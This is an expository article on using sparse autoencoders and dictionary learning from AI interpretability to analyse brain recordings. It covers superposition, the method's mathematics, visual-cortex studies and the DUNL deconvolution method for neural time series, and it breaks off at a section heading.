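# Applying sparse dictionary learning from AI interpretability to brain recordings

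## Sparse dictionaries, superposition and what brain recordings measure

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of statistical methods that describe each observation in a dataset as a weighted sum of a few patterns. The patterns come from a larger stock, the dictionary, which the method learns from the same data. In the 1990s neuroscientists used it to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. Since 2022 researchers in AI interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside artificial neural networks, have used a simple version of it, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split the internal activity of language models into parts that people can name. Since 2023 several groups have carried the tool back to neuroscience and applied it to brain recordings, or to artificial networks that learned from such recordings. (Neuroscientists also write "SAE" for "sequential autoencoder",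 a different kind of network.)

It is unclear whether the parts that sparse dictionary learning extracts from brain recordings exist in the brain or are products of the method. It is also unclear whether AI researchers can use the method's success or failure on brains to judge how far to trust it on their own networks.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

If an experimenter records 100 neurons at once, each moment yields 100 numbers. These are the coordinates of a point in activity space, which has one axis per neuron. A feature is a property of the input or task that the network or brain area represents, such as an edge at a certain tilt, a mouse's running speed, or the fact that a text is in Korean. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activity space. The point moves along that direction when the property is present, and moves further when the property is stronger.

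In the simplest case, each feature has its own neuron, so its direction lies along one axis and a researcher can find the features by studying neurons one at a time. But many neurons respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while neurons that respond to only one feature are called monosemantic. The closest term in neuroscience is mixed selectivity, which describes a neuron whose response depends on several variables. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) treats polysemanticity and mixed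 selectivity as one phenomenon, but they correspond only loosely, because the variables in mixed selectivity can be related. For example, a neuron that responds to a tone only when a reward is likely has mixed selectivity, even though the tone and the reward are related.

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that are not all perpendicular. An $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Features then interfere with each other, because activity along one direction also registers as weak activity along directions that overlap with it. If each feature is rare, two overlapping features seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm.

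Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in small networks trained to pass five artificial features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of the examples, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others. This matters for brain recordings because variables such as running speed and arousal have a value at every moment and so are not sparse.

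However, a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a minimal counterexample in which each of four mutually exclusive features determines which of four words comes next. A single neuron, either on or off, helps to predict the word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, although no directions overlap.

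In AI, the premise is now disputed. Cammarata, who worked on the early image-model studies, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that those studies misread their canonical examples, including the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do, so the need for SAEs in language models is also disputed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the model's output instead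 of what makes it fire. They found two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

That last method is hard to apply to a brain, because experimenters who record neurons see when they fire but usually can't see what each spike does downstream. A biological neuron could therefore look polysemantic from its inputs and still have a single role.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

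Write the activity at one moment as a list of $n$ numbers, $x$. Sparse dictionary learning assumes that

$$x \approx Dz,$$

where $D$ is a table with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. Each column is one direction in activity space, and $z$ is a list of $m$ weights, nearly all of them zero. The dictionary is overcomplete when $m$ is larger than $n$. In that case infinitely many choices of $z$ can reproduce the same $x$, and the demand for sparsity has to single one out.

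An SAE learns $D$ together with a quick way of computing $z$. The encoder turns activity into weights, and the decoder turns the weights back into activity:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b.$$

Here $W$ is a table of learned encoder weights, $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Whether a latent corresponds to a feature is an empirical question, and the equations do not answer it. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over the data:

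$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the latents times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Ideally, researchers would penalise the number of active latents, but that count changes only in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient for training. They use the L1 sum instead. They also fix the length of each column of $D$ at one. Otherwise training could double the length of the columns and halve the latents, which would cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

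The substitute penalty also systematically shrinks the activation for every detected feature below the feature's true strength. Suppose one feature of strength 1 is present and the right latent responds with activation $z$. The loss is then $(1-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty for this reason. Their TopK autoencoder, which follows a 2013 design by Makhzani and Frey, keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero:

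$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(x-b)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2.$$

The researcher now chooses the number of active latents, $k$, directly, and the shrinkage goes away. But $k$ is still an assumption, and every moment gets the same number of active latents however much is going on. In both versions, some latents also die during training, meaning they stop responding to any input. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, and that 7% died in their largest autoencoder with them.

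A dictionary can achieve a low loss without learning anything about the structure of the data. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an autoencoder with unlimited latents and $k=1$ (one active latent per input), which can reconstruct perfectly by assigning a direction to every possible data point.

### An example with two neurons

Suppose two neurons respond to three features. Feature one drives only the first neuron, so its direction is (1, 0). Feature two drives only the second, with direction (0, 1). Feature three drives both equally, with direction (0.71, 0.71), which has length one up to rounding.

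Now the neurons respond with (0.71, 0.71). Feature three alone, at strength 1, reproduces this response exactly, with an L1 penalty of 1. Features one and two together, at 0.71 each, also reproduce it, with a penalty of 1.42. So do the weights $(0.71(1-t),\ 0.71(1-t),\ t)$ for any $t$ between 0 and 1, with a penalty of $1.42-0.42t$. All these solutions have zero reconstruction error, so only the penalty determines the choice among them. It is lowest at $t=1$, where only feature three is active.

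If features one and two really occurred together, that answer is wrong, and the response contains no sign of the error. The same problem can arise when the features have unequal strengths. If feature one occurs at 0.9 and feature two at 0.4, the strengths in the true reading sum to 1.3, but feature one at 0.5 plus feature three at 0.57 produces the same response with a sum of about 1.07. The L1 penalty therefore favors the false reading, and counting active latents would not distinguish the two readings because each uses two. Elhage and colleagues describe the general problem that one activation vector has several possible readings when features are less sparse than the arrangement allows for. Mathematicians have worked out how rarely features must coincide, and how distinct their directions must be, for the data to determine the dictionary.

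The SAE's encoder adds another difficulty because it computes $z$ in a single pass, whereas classical sparse coding searches for the best $z$ afresh for every $x$. For the latent for feature three to stay at zero whenever feature one or feature two occurs alone, at any strength, it can have no positive weight from either neuron and no positive offset. But then it also stays at zero when feature three occurs. A TopK encoder with $k=1$ avoids this problem by comparing latents with one another. The response (0.71, 0.71) has overlaps of 0.71, 0.71 and 1 with the three directions, and the encoder keeps only the largest. However, setting $k=1$ means the encoder can never represent two features at the same moment. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved more generally that when two or more sources can be active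 at once and the sources outnumber the dimensions, an encoder made of one linear step and a fixed nonlinearity cannot recover all the sparse codes, even where a full search could.

### From images to language models and back to neurons

The mathematics of sparse dictionary learning is older than its use in AI. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, respond to short edges at a particular place, tilt and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether an efficient description of the visual world would by itself produce such responses. They took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest and learned 192 patterns, so that any patch could be rebuilt from a few of them. Their penalty was lower for one large coefficient than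 for the same activity spread over two, which is the same property that decides the two-neuron example.

Most of the learned patterns were small oriented edges. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gave patterns that mostly resembled no known cortical cell. The learned patterns matched real simple cells well but not exactly, with an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves compared with about 1.5 in the cells. A year later, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) developed the theory for codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, and proposed that V1 uses such a code.

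Olshausen and Field modeled images and recorded no neurons, so their work is not a precedent for what neuroscientists now do with SAEs. Their $x$ was an image patch, and the entries of $z$ stood for neurons. In the recent studies, $x$ is the activity of the neurons, and the latents are something the neurons are supposed to carry jointly. Taken literally, the 1996 theory is even a reason to doubt the newer project in V1, because if the neurons already are the sparse code, a dictionary learned from their activity should mostly recover the individual neurons.

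Sparse coding theory has not settled how V1 works. In *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) warn that a brain area can have few neurons active at a time without using a sparse code in Olshausen and Field's sense. They also cite evidence that V1 activity is less sparse than previously thought.

Early sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also took images as input. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, describes versions from the early 2010s that learned edges from pictures such as handwritten digits. Researchers began applying SAEs to activations inside networks as part of work on superposition. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), the AI company Conjecture built artificial activations from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and found that an SAE with an L1 penalty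 recovered them. This worked only when the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, fell within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE could reconstruct the data well and still miss the directions, a failure that was detectable only because the true directions were known.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, then applied the method to small language models and explicitly equated the task with the one Olshausen and Field set in 1997. The SAE's directions scored higher than single units and PCA directions on an automated test in which a second language model tries to describe each direction and predict its activity. The advantage shrank with depth and was small in the final layer. Bricken and colleagues scaled up the method, training dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on 8 billion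 samples from a layer of only 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues reached 16 million latents on GPT-4.

These ideas soon returned to neuroscience. Klindt and colleagues posted their analysis of three datasets of visual responses in October 2023, the same month *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared. Some researchers have also worked in both fields. Trenton Bricken, first author on *Towards Monosemanticity*, wrote a doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), that combines the SAE work with a theory of human memory and ideas taken from the cerebellum.

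### What brain recordings measure

An AI researcher can measure the exact activity of every unit in a network, as often as needed. Brain recording methods all fall far short of this, in different ways.

Spike recording uses fine electrodes to detect the brief voltage pulses, or spikes, by which neurons signal. Software assigns each spike to a neuron by its shape and position. Calcium imaging detects spikes less directly, using a microscope to film a protein in the neurons that glows when calcium enters the cell, as happens when it fires. The glow outlasts the spike by a substantial fraction of a second, which blurs together events that are close in time. Fibre photometry collects the same kind of light through an optical fibre instead of a microscope, so all the labelled cells near the tip merge into one signal. Researchers can label only one cell type, such as neurons that release dopamine,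 to restrict the signal to those cells.

The two most common methods in humans need no surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, which come from the summed currents of very many neurons and are blurred by the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Blood oxygen rises some seconds after local neural activity. A voxel two millimetres across contains on the order of a hundred thousand neurons. The figures below are rough, typical values, and individual laboratories go well beyond them.

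| Method | Units recorded at once | Samples in one hour | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike recording | Tens to hundreds of neurons per probe | 72,000, in bins of 50 milliseconds | Chance variation in spike counts |
| Calcium imaging | Hundreds to some ten thousand neurons | 10,000 to 100,000 frames | Too few photons, and light from surrounding tissue |
| Fibre photometry | One signal per fibre, usually one to a few fibres | 100,000 or more | Movement, and fading of the glow |
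| EEG | About 20 to 250 electrodes | 900,000, at 250 per second | Muscles and eye movements |
| fMRI | Tens of thousands of voxels | 1,800 to 3,600 scans | Head movement, heartbeat and breathing |

The most obvious difference from AI is the amount of data. An hour of spike recordings gives about a hundred thousand times fewer samples than Bricken and colleagues used for 512 artificial neurons, and the effective number is even smaller because successive samples are similar. An SAE with thousands of latents has more than enough capacity to memorise such a recording.

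Noise can bias the result as well as make it less precise. A neuron that fires five spikes a second produces on average a quarter of a spike in a 50-millisecond bin, so most bins are empty whatever the neuron represents. The raw data therefore look sparse for a reason unrelated to features. The squared error in the SAE's loss also penalizes an error of one spike equally in quiet and busy neurons, although the counts of busy neurons vary far more by chance. Unless the researcher rescales the data or changes the loss, the busiest neurons will have the most influence on the dictionary.

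Signals can be mixed in a brain recording because of how they were measured. Electrodes and microscopes record a small sample of the neurons in an area, and two directions that are perpendicular across the whole area can overlap heavily in the sample. In fMRI and EEG, the measurement itself mixes signals. A voxel that responds to both faces and food may contain monosemantic neurons, some for faces and others for food. Separating the two signals would be useful, but it wouldn't be evidence that the brain uses superposition. Photometry with a single fibre gives an activity space with only one axis, so any decomposition has to find patterns in how the signal changes over time.

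### Where the dictionary comes from

Studies that report "sparse features" of brain activity have learned their dictionaries in three different places, and the place affects which claims a study can support.

The most direct method is to learn the dictionary from the recording itself. Here $x$ holds the responses of real neurons or voxels, and each column of $D$ is a combination of them. Klindt and colleagues did this when they looked for directions in visual responses that are easier to interpret than single neurons. A direction found this way is at least a pattern in the recorded activity. But the noise and missing neurons just described also affect it, so it needs to be compared with single neurons, older decompositions such as PCA, and ideally shuffled data that contain no features.

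Other researchers first train an artificial network on recordings and then learn the dictionary on the network's internal activity. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses POYO+, a transformer (the architecture behind language models) that predicts variables such as running speed and pupil position from calcium traces. The SAE is placed between the encoded traces and the predictions. The network can filter out noise and pool many recording sessions, and researchers can set chosen latents to zero (ablation) to see which predictions get worse. However, the results describe the network, which keeps whatever helps with its task and may combine signals that no single brain area combines. A latent that tracks running speed inside POYO+ shows that running speed can be computed from the recording, but not that the recorded neurons represent it along one direction.

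A dictionary can also come from an AI model that has never received any brain data. A person in a scanner hears a story or looks at pictures, an AI model processes the same material, and an SAE splits the model's activity into latents. Researchers can then fit an encoding model, a regression that predicts each voxel's response from those latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) uses a simpler method. It compares each latent's activity with each voxel's response by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns are proportional, and assigns each voxel the latent that matches it best. Scanner noise cannot distort the dictionary, because it is finished before the brain recording is used, and the latents come with examples that help researchers name them. But a latent for food will predict any voxel that becomes more active when food is in view, whether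 that voxel responds to food, to its colours or to the round plates it comes on. The latents therefore need to be compared with the same model's activity before the SAE split it up, and with plain labels of what the pictures show. If those predict the voxel equally well, the latents have made the prediction easier to interpret but have not shown that the brain divides the world as they do.

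## Visual cortex: directions that are easier to interpret than single neurons

The search for superposition in brain recordings effectively starts with the 2023 paper by Klindt and colleagues, who also analysed an artificial image network for comparison. In all three of their brain datasets, the directions they found were easier to interpret than single neurons or voxels. The significance of this result depends on how they measured interpretability and how their method picks directions.

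### Scoring a direction without human judges

Earlier researchers measured a neuron's interpretability by paying people to predict which images excite it. In the standard task, a participant sees nine images that strongly excite the neuron and nine that barely excite it, then picks which of two new images also excites it strongly. The choice is easy if the neuron responds to one recognisable thing. One such study cost $12,000, so Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with a formula.

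Their interpretability index starts from a direction $u$ in activity space. It ranks every image in the dataset by how strongly it excites that direction, keeps the top five ($M=5$), and averages how similar those five are to one another:

$$\mathrm{II}(u)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathrm{sim}(x_j,x_k).$$

(The formula divides by the number of images rather than the number of pairs, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order.) Suppose a neuron's top five images are three cats and two car fronts, and two images count as similar only if they have the same label. Four of the ten pairs match, three of cats and one of car fronts, so the average similarity across pairs is 0.4. A direction whose top five images were all cats would score 1.

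They used a finer measure of similarity, LPIPS, for most of the work. It passes two images through a network trained to classify images and measures how differently the network's layers respond to them. Because LPIPS is a distance, the index is negative, and values nearer zero mean the images are more alike.

They also automated the human task. A program compares each of the two new images with the nine exciting ones and picks the one closest to any of the nine. The share of correct picks is the direction's accuracy, and most of the brain results use this accuracy rather than the index. To make the task harder, they drew images from the middle of the direction's range of activity instead of the extremes.

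The program's choices matched people's with an AUC of 0.71 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) for neurons in the early layers of ResNet50, a widely used image network. The match was worse in later layers. Klindt and colleagues called the measure a good first proxy with room for improvement, and kept their network analysis to an early layer. But two of their three brain datasets come from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing where neurons respond to whole objects, and neuroscientists usually model IT with the late layers of image networks. The measure is therefore least trustworthy for the kind of neuron in those two datasets.

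A 2024 successor, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel), measured this weakness by comparing automated scores with human ratings of 767 units from nine image models. For individual units, the correlation was about 0.50 with LPIPS and 0.80 with DreamSim, a newer similarity measure tuned to human judgements. Noise in the human ratings limits the correlation to 0.82. LPIPS did nearly as well as DreamSim when scores were averaged over whole models, so it is more reliable for comparing large groups of directions than for judging individual ones.

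### K-means against a sparse autoencoder

Klindt and colleagues found directions mainly with K-means, a clustering method decades older than the SAE. Each image is a point in activity space, and K-means starts by placing $K$ centres among the points. It then assigns each image to the centre whose direction is most similar and moves each centre to the average of its images, repeating these two steps until nothing changes. Each centre has one number per neuron, so it can serve as a direction.

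K-means is in effect a sparse dictionary with exactly one active entry per image. It therefore has to put a picture of a dog with a ball into a single cluster, a limitation it shares with a TopK encoder with $k=1$. *SplInterp* (2025) derives SAEs as a generalisation of K-means. It also reports a small test on 100 points in the plane drawn from three clusters, in which a TopK SAE always reconstructed the points more accurately than K-means did.

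The network comparison used an early layer, with 256 neurons, of a ResNet50 trained on small pictures in ten categories. K-means directions had a mean index of -0.0159. The best SAE reached -0.0188, which was better than single neurons but worse than K-means. The units are arbitrary, so the size of this gap has no direct meaning. K-means also beat PCA, independent component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation. Its score hardly changed between 128, 256 and 512 clusters.

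This is weak evidence that K-means is the better tool. The index depends only on how alike the top five images look, so it doesn't measure how well a method reconstructs the activity or whether it can represent two things at once. The SAE was also simple, with an L1 penalty and only 50,000 training samples. SAE results also vary by layer. Zimmermann and colleagues, who did not test K-means, scored interpretability from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. They saw no strong benefit from SAEs in a GoogLeNet layer where the original neurons already averaged 0.912. In a less interpretable layer of ResNet50, an SAE with ten times as many latents as neurons raised the average from 0.854 to as much as 0.922.

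There is better evidence that *some* combinations of neurons are easier for people to interpret than single neurons. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reports three experiments with 15,720 responses from the 393 participants who passed the attention checks. Participants saw images chosen using either single ResNet50 neurons or directions from non-negative matrix factorisation, and did better with the directions. The advantage grew in deeper layers, where LPIPS had failed to match people. Switching off a direction also lowered the network's confidence in its answer more than switching off a neuron did, so the network uses these directions. According to the paper, the task measures how coherent a set of images looks, which is only a loose proxy for understanding, and participants can sometimes solve it by category alone (for example, when all the images on one side show fish).

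### Feature synergy

K-means directions can involve every neuron in a layer. To see whether much smaller groups would do, Klindt and colleagues also tested every pair of neurons. They put both neurons' activity on the same scale, added the two, and computed

$$\mathrm{Synergy}(a,b)=\mathrm{II}(a+b)-\max[\mathrm{II}(a),\mathrm{II}(b)].$$

A positive value means that the sum is easier to interpret than the more interpretable of the two neurons. One would expect this if, for example, one neuron responded to cats and cars and the other to cats and keyboards. Cats would then produce the largest sum, and cars and keyboards would rank lower.

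Most pairs of neurons in the image network had negative synergy, meaning that adding them together usually made them harder to interpret. A good fraction of pairs had positive synergy, and correlated neurons had slightly higher synergy. Neurons that were already interpretable had the least room for improvement. The same pattern appeared in both sets of monkey recordings.

But some pairs will get high values by luck, because a layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs and each score depends on just five images. The paper displays the best pairs, whose scores luck is likely to have inflated most. Interpretable neurons also gain least partly because the formula subtracts the better neuron's own score. A useful check would be to pick the best pairs on half of the images and score them on the other half.

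### Three sets of brain recordings

**Objects and faces in macaque IT.** The first recordings, from *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* by Vinken, Prince and colleagues, cover 449 sites in and around macaque face patches, regions of IT where many cells respond more to faces than to other objects. The animals saw 447 faces and 932 other objects. Vinken and colleagues had found that face cells also give graded responses to objects, and that a cell's responses to objects predict how strongly it prefers faces. They took this as a sign that the cells use a general code for objects.

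K-means found clusters for faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters. Klindt and colleagues report that the gain in accuracy over single sites was at least as large as in the image network, but they show it as curves and give no summary number for any of the brain datasets. They concluded that groups of features in superposition span the general object space. However, a recording site can pick up more than one neuron, so a site can have mixed responses even if none of its neurons do.

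Newer recordings also cast doubt on a single fixed code. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) tracked the tuning of face cells in macaques in steps of 20 milliseconds. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the cells encoded it along the same direction as they encoded objects. Then the direction for faces reversed in 62% of cells in one face patch and 57% in another, and the cells became sensitive to details that distinguish one face from another. Nothing similar happened for objects. K-means uses one number per neuron and image. If that number is an average over the whole response to a face, it blends the two codes, and a cell can look mixed because it switched from one code to the other.

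The second dataset has 159 neurons from a single macaque face patch, AM, and 2,100 greyscale images of human and monkey faces. It is the hardest test of the three because the original study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) trained β-VAEs on faces. A β-VAE is a network that compresses images into a few numbers and is pushed during training to make each number stand for a separate property, such as age or gender. The study found that single neurons closely matched single properties, as one would expect if the neurons were monosemantic.

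Klindt and colleagues again found higher accuracy for clusters than for neurons at every level of difficulty. They could use only brightness and LPIPS because the dataset has no category labels and no colour. They then compared both neurons and clusters with the properties in 400 β-VAEs, and the clusters tended to match better. They accept that single neurons sometimes match such properties but argue that groups of neurons match them better. This is their strongest result on brain data because it doesn't depend on how closely the top images resemble each other. However, it could also be an effect of noise. A single neuron's response to an image varies by chance, and combining many neurons averages out much of that variation. If the noise is independent, the average of 25 similarly tuned neurons has a fifth of the noise of one. Clusters could therefore correlate better with age or gender even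 if each neuron cleanly represented one property.

The third dataset contains fMRI recordings from eight people, who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. The units are voxels in more than a dozen visual areas. Klindt and colleagues report this analysis for only one person, in whom clusters were more accurate than voxels in every area. The gain tended to be larger for colour similarity in early areas such as V1, and for category-label similarity in areas selective for faces and bodies.

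The clusters also carried over better than voxels from one person to another, and between two sessions that shared 88 images. To transfer a cluster, the researchers kept its list of images and averaged the second brain's responses to them. This applies the first brain's grouping of the images to the second brain, an advantage that voxels don't have. If the researchers measured agreement on the same images, the method itself produces some of that agreement. The researchers also describe voxels as combinations of many neurons, so a gain over voxels is not evidence of superposition among neurons.

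### From coherent directions to superposition

Klindt and colleagues worded their conclusion carefully, writing that their evidence is "consistent with" superposition, that the findings "largely" transfer to neural data, and that the brain "might" use superposition. They also hoped that others would develop better metrics and better ways to find features. *From superposition to sparse codes*, a 2025 perspective by Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, reports that combinations of neurons outperform single units on average, and adds a mathematical theory to support this. Even the first paper's careful wording seems somewhat generous to superposition, for several reasons.

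A direction can be easier to interpret than any single neuron even without superposition. Suppose cats drive two neurons equally, along (0.71, 0.71), and cars drive the first up and the second down, along (0.71, -0.71). Both neurons respond to cats and cars, so telling the two features apart requires reading the neurons together. But the two directions are perpendicular, and there are only two features for two neurons, whereas superposition requires more features than neurons. These results don't measure the number of features. The main network comparison used as many clusters as neurons, and doubling the number of clusters made no difference to the index. Overlap between the cluster centres wouldn't establish superposition either. Firing rates can't be negative, so the average responses to any two groups of images overlap unless the groups drive entirely separate neurons.

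Clustering also has a built-in advantage on this measure. According to the paper's appendices, a cluster is most active for the images closest to its centre. In the first dataset, the top five images for a single site only need to evoke similar responses at that site, while the top five for a cluster need to evoke similar activity across all 449 sites together. If images that look alike evoke similar activity, as they do in almost any visual system, the cluster's images will look more alike whether or not the cluster corresponds to a feature. The difference between areas in the fMRI data fits this explanation, since images that evoke similar activity in V1 should share colours and those that do so in a face area should share a category. It would also explain why clusters score higher than neurons even in an untrained network.

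When Klindt and colleagues moved step by step from one cluster centre in the image network to another, the index fell sharply in between, so not every point in activity space is equally interpretable. But the drop may reflect a scarcity of images between the centres. K-means puts its centres where images are dense, and halfway between two distant centres there may be so few that the closest five are far from the point and from each other. A fairer control would pick random images as centres and score their nearest neighbours. If those scored as well as the clusters, the K-means result would show only that similar images evoke similar activity.

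Finally, both monkey datasets sample a tiny part of IT, so they could miss a neuron devoted to round objects, for example. A weighted sum of the recorded neurons would then approximate the missing neuron and track roundness better than any single recorded neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), a theoretical paper that assumes superposition, lists as a partial counterargument to it that tuning is strikingly similar across individuals and species, from V1 cells to face cells, which suggests that some prominent features reliably get dedicated neurons. Recording many more neurons from the same patch would help test this, because the advantage of combinations over the best single neuron should shrink if dedicated neurons exist but not otherwise.

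## Dopamine, thalamic and olfactory neurons: sparse autoencoders with a built-in model of events

The visual studies gave each neuron one number per image, which hides any change during a response, such as the switch in the face cells' code about 100 milliseconds after a face appears. In *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals* (2024; published in *Neuron* in March 2025), Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues built a sparse autoencoder that works on the time course itself. Their method, DUNL (deconvolutional unrolled neural learning), models a neuron's activity as a series of responses to separate events.

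Because DUNL can work on one neuron at a time, its dictionary contains shapes in time, called kernels, instead of directions in activity space. DUNL can't establish superposition, because a neuron can respond early to one variable and later to another even in a brain area with more neurons than it needs to encode each variable separately. Ba (2025) nevertheless writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an essay about the project, that neurons typically encode several concepts in superposition.

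### A neuron's activity as a sum of responses

Take one neuron on one trial, and cut time into short bins. DUNL assumes that the expected activity in bin $t$ is

$$\mu(t) = g\Big(a + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{s} h_k(t-s)\,z_k(s)\Big).$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's baseline. Each kernel $h_k$ describes how activity rises and falls after one type of event. The code $z_k(s)$ is the strength of the response to an event of type $k$ in bin $s$, and it is zero in nearly every bin. The inner sum is a convolution, which puts a copy of the kernel at each event and scales it by the response strength.

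The function $g$ and the noise model depend on the recording. For calcium signals, $g$ leaves its input unchanged and the noise is Gaussian, which gives the squared error of an ordinary SAE. For spikes, DUNL uses a Poisson or binomial model of counts. Unlike squared error, both account for spike counts varying more by chance when a neuron fires more. With Poisson counts, $g$ is the exponential function, and with binomial counts it is close to exponential at ordinary firing rates, so adding responses inside $g$ multiplies their effects on the firing rate. If one event alone doubles the rate and another triples it, the model predicts a sixfold rate when they coincide, whereas adding the two increases would give a fourfold rate.

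Training fits the kernels and codes to make the recorded activity probable, with an L1 penalty on the codes and, in some applications, a penalty on jagged kernels. Each kernel has a fixed norm of one, like the columns of $D$ in an ordinary SAE.

The researcher chooses the number of kernels, $K$, which ranges from one to five in the paper's experiments on real neurons. Even two kernels can form an overcomplete dictionary, because each can start in any bin where it fits within the trial. A six-second trial in 25-millisecond bins gives 240 measurements, while two 400-millisecond kernels have 450 possible starting points between them. If the researcher supplies the event times, DUNL sets the code to zero everywhere else and estimates only the strengths.

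### Turning a solver into a network

Classical sparse coding finds the code by repeating a small correction many times. Algorithm unrolling writes out a fixed number of these repetitions as the layers of a neural network. Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), in *Algorithm Unrolling*, trace the link between networks and sparse coding solvers to work by Gregor and LeCun in 2010. In DUNL, each layer computes

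$$z_k \leftarrow S\big(z_k + \alpha\, h_k \star (x-\mu)\big).$$

The layer first predicts the activity $\mu$ from the current codes and subtracts this prediction from the recorded activity $x$. It then slides each kernel along the remainder (the operation $\star$) and raises the code wherever the two match. The step size $\alpha$ limits the change. Finally, $S$ moves every value towards zero by $\alpha\lambda$ and sets the smallest values to zero.

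Every encoder weight is therefore part of a kernel that the decoder also uses, whereas an ordinary SAE's encoder weights can differ from its dictionary. An ordinary SAE also resembles this network with only one layer, because a single correction that starts from zero and allows only positive codes is a linear step followed by a ReLU. Tolooshams and colleagues recommend about 100 layers when the event times are known and about 1,000 when they are unknown and the kernels may be similar. The extra layers address the weakness that O'Neill and colleagues proved for single-pass encoders, but the L1 penalty still biases the codes. Tolooshams and Ba noted this bias for earlier unrolled networks in *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning* (2021).

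An example with two overlapping events shows what the layers do. Suppose a neuron fires 2 spikes per bin at baseline, and a tone and a drop of juice arrive one bin apart. The tone's kernel is (0.8, 0.6) and its strength on this trial is 5, so it adds 4 spikes and then 3. The juice's kernel is (0.6, 0.8) and its strength is 10, so it adds 6 spikes and then 8. If the responses simply add and there is no noise, the counts in five successive bins are 2, 6, 11, 10 and 2, with the third bin containing spikes from both events.

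Suppose the event times are known, the step size is 1 and there is no penalty. The first layer multiplies each kernel by the activity above baseline at the time of its event and adds up the products. This gives $0.8\times4+0.6\times9=8.6$ for the tone and $0.6\times9+0.8\times8=11.8$ for the juice. Both strengths are too high because both sums include all nine extra spikes in the shared bin. The second layer predicts the activity from these strengths and, because the prediction is too large, lowers them to 4.4 and 8.7. The third layer gives 5.5 and 10.2, the fourth gives 4.9 and 9.8, and the values settle at 5 and 10.

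Real spike counts are much noisier. The count in a bin with 11 expected spikes has a standard deviation of about 3, so the strengths estimated from one trial are rough. The kernels are more reliable because DUNL learns them from many trials.

### Simulations with known answers

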